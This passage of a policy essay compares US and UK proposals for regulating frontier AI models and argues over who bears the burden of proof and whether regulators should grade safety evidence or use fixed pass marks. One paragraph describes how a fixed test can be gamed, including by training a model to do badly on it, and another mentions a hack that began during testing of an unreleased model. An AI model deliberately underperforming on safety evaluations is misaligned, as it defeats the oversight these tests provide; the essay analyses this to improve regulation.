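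The government does not have to accept these recommendations. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had said earlier that ministers would consider regulation if the voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public, according to International Business Times UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety*. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, listed oversight by independent experts as one of four necessary guardrails, WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reported.

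### Proposals in the US Congress

American federal law does not require a developer to prove anything about a frontier model before releasing it. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Members of Congress have since proposed several stricter systems, which differ most in what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

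| Proposal | Who would judge, and what | If the evidence settles nothing |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers judge the developer's safety framework, and the Commerce Department can act against imminent catastrophic risk | The model stays available |
| MONITOR Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department decides before release | The model waits |
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) reviews the model before release | The model can go ahead once the developer follows the NSA's recommendations, or if the review is late |
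| Anthropic's draft bill | A court decides whether the government may block the model | The model stays available |

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, has the most detailed system for judging evidence. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and a licensing scheme for verifiers, who would decide whether a very large developer's framework would reduce catastrophic risk adequately if the company followed it. A separate auditor would check whether the company follows it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises this arrangement because the standard can change with the technology, without a new law.

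That fixes the weakness in SB 53, since a verifier could reject a framework that promised only two days of questions. But a developer with a good framework could still run a poor test. The auditor would need to check that the virologists had two months and a working copy of the retrained model, but a compliance audit could easily check only that a report exists. The bill would work better if the auditor also had to grade the evidence for each model.

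As introduced, the bill would also bar states from adding substantive rules on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock called an earlier draft that also relied on private verifiers the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful overall because it overrode so much state law. In November Trahan published an outline, without bill text, that would keep stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). That approach would be better for grading, because a state could try a graded scheme before anyone imposed one on the whole country.

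Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act in a press release on 3 December (Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that the act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which places the burden on the developer. The article also reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Evaluators who sit with the testing team would know much more about its process than a reader of its reports. Courts, by contrast, consider liability only after somebody has been hurt.

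A Senate draft from September combined both approaches. It would give companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care is itself a graded standard, since it depends on how much precaution was reasonable given the danger.

The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, would not require evaluators to have a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

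The virus example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the government has to show that danger is more likely than not. It loses if there was no testing, when the chance of danger is 10%, and after a clean two-day test, when the chance is 7.6%. It loses even if the two-day test raises an alarm, because the chance is then only 40%. A developer under this rule has no legal reason to test its model well, because a thorough test could only give the government evidence to use against it. If the developer instead has to show that the chance is below 1%, it fails with no test or with the two-day test and comes close with the two-month test, so it has good reason to improve its testing.

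There is still a case for putting the burden on the government. A company and the people its model would have helped may both lose a great deal from a wrongful refusal. Nobody can prove that a model is harmless, so a strict enough regulator could refuse everything. Lawyers distinguish the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading whoever decides. A law could require the developer to produce evidence of a stated grade for each critical claim. If the developer didn't, the regulator would have to refuse the release. If it did, the regulator would have to give reasons for refusing anyway. This seems fairer than putting the whole burden on either side, and it gives the grades a definite legal effect.

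Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown only after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. An incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing. The hack of Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began during a test with an unreleased model, so it might not have counted.

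### Objections to letting regulators grade

Companies will worry about how a regulator uses the wide discretion that grading evidence gives it. Two reviewers may grade the same report differently, as toxicologists did even with a detailed checklist, and a company that gets the stricter reviewer will feel cheated. A regulator might also grade a national champion leniently. Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and a low EU grade for an American company would bring the same accusation.

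Written reasons are the best protection against favouritism. If the regulator publishes its criteria beforehand and explains each deduction, a company can point to a rival whose report had the same fault but lost fewer marks. Two reviewers can also grade each critical claim separately before they discuss their grades. These steps won't end disagreement over grades, but they make favouritism easier to prove.

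Grading the claims should also help a regulator's decisions survive an appeal. American courts can set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary. The Supreme Court did so in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), where an agency had dropped a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts without adequately explaining why. The Court told judges in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC*, a nuclear waste case from the same year, to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Under these two rulings, an agency's difficult technical judgements are more likely to survive if it records its reasons. The drawback is that in a safety case with five graded claims, a company's lawyers can dispute five grades instead of a single verdict.

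Delay is a harder problem. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days for its review, with one possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In that time reviewers could read about a two-month test but could not repeat it. Because the developer may go ahead with the model if the government misses its deadline, it could gain by sending a huge and confusing file on the first day. The regulator could address this by starting the review period only when the file is complete. It could save more time by reviewing the test plan before testing starts, when a fault such as an incomplete list of laboratory steps is still easy to fix.

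Many regulators also lack people who could grade this evidence well. The US government's AI testing centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* makes a similar complaint about the office that would license the verifiers. Recruitment won't be easy either. Of the 13 people who wrote the Carnegie report on California's law, one has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic. Private assessors can do some of the work, but Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-sponsored the NSA bill, argues that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers.

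Closer inspection also worries companies with secrets to protect. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the audits in the draft before FRONTIER could put trade secrets at risk. That is a reason for strict confidentiality, but not much of a reason to prefer a pass mark, because someone has to see the evidence to apply one.

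### Objections to fixed pass marks

A fixed pass mark avoids several of these problems. Suppose the rule is that a model may be released if it scores below 60% on a named virology test. Every company faces the same threshold, an official with little training can apply it in a day, and an appeal is mostly about whether the score was calculated correctly. An official with no discretion is also harder for a minister to influence. These are serious advantages if a regulator is weak, hurried or open to political pressure.

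But the rule covers only the test it names, so a developer can pass by using poor elicitation, counting refusals as failures, or training the model to do badly on that test. The regulator could add a rule against each trick, but the developer could look for another that the rules don't cover. The mark also goes out of date quickly, as most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work did, and a legislature could take years to replace a test written into law. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposed a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI in Britain.

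Fixed marks also require expertise, because somebody has to choose the test and defend the figure of 60%. But a few specialists can do that once for all developers, whereas grading needs specialists for every case. A regulator with ten qualified people might reasonably use fixed marks for scam messages and reserve its graders for viruses.

A regulator can also make requirements pass-or-fail where they need no judgement, and grade the rest. The developer must have kept every transcript, registered its tests in advance and supplied a hash of the tested model. The regulator can check these without a virologist and send back any file that lacks one. It can then grade whether the two months of questions would have exposed a dangerous model, and apply the combined rule that fails a case with a critical flaw.

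The law also has to specify what happens to the model during an appeal. If the company wants to publish the model file, it should have to wait, because it could still publish after winning the appeal, but nobody could undo a release that the court later found unsafe. If the model is already on a website, the company can switch it off and on again, so the regulator could let it keep running if the finding concerns the scam messages and insist on a suspension if it concerns the virus.
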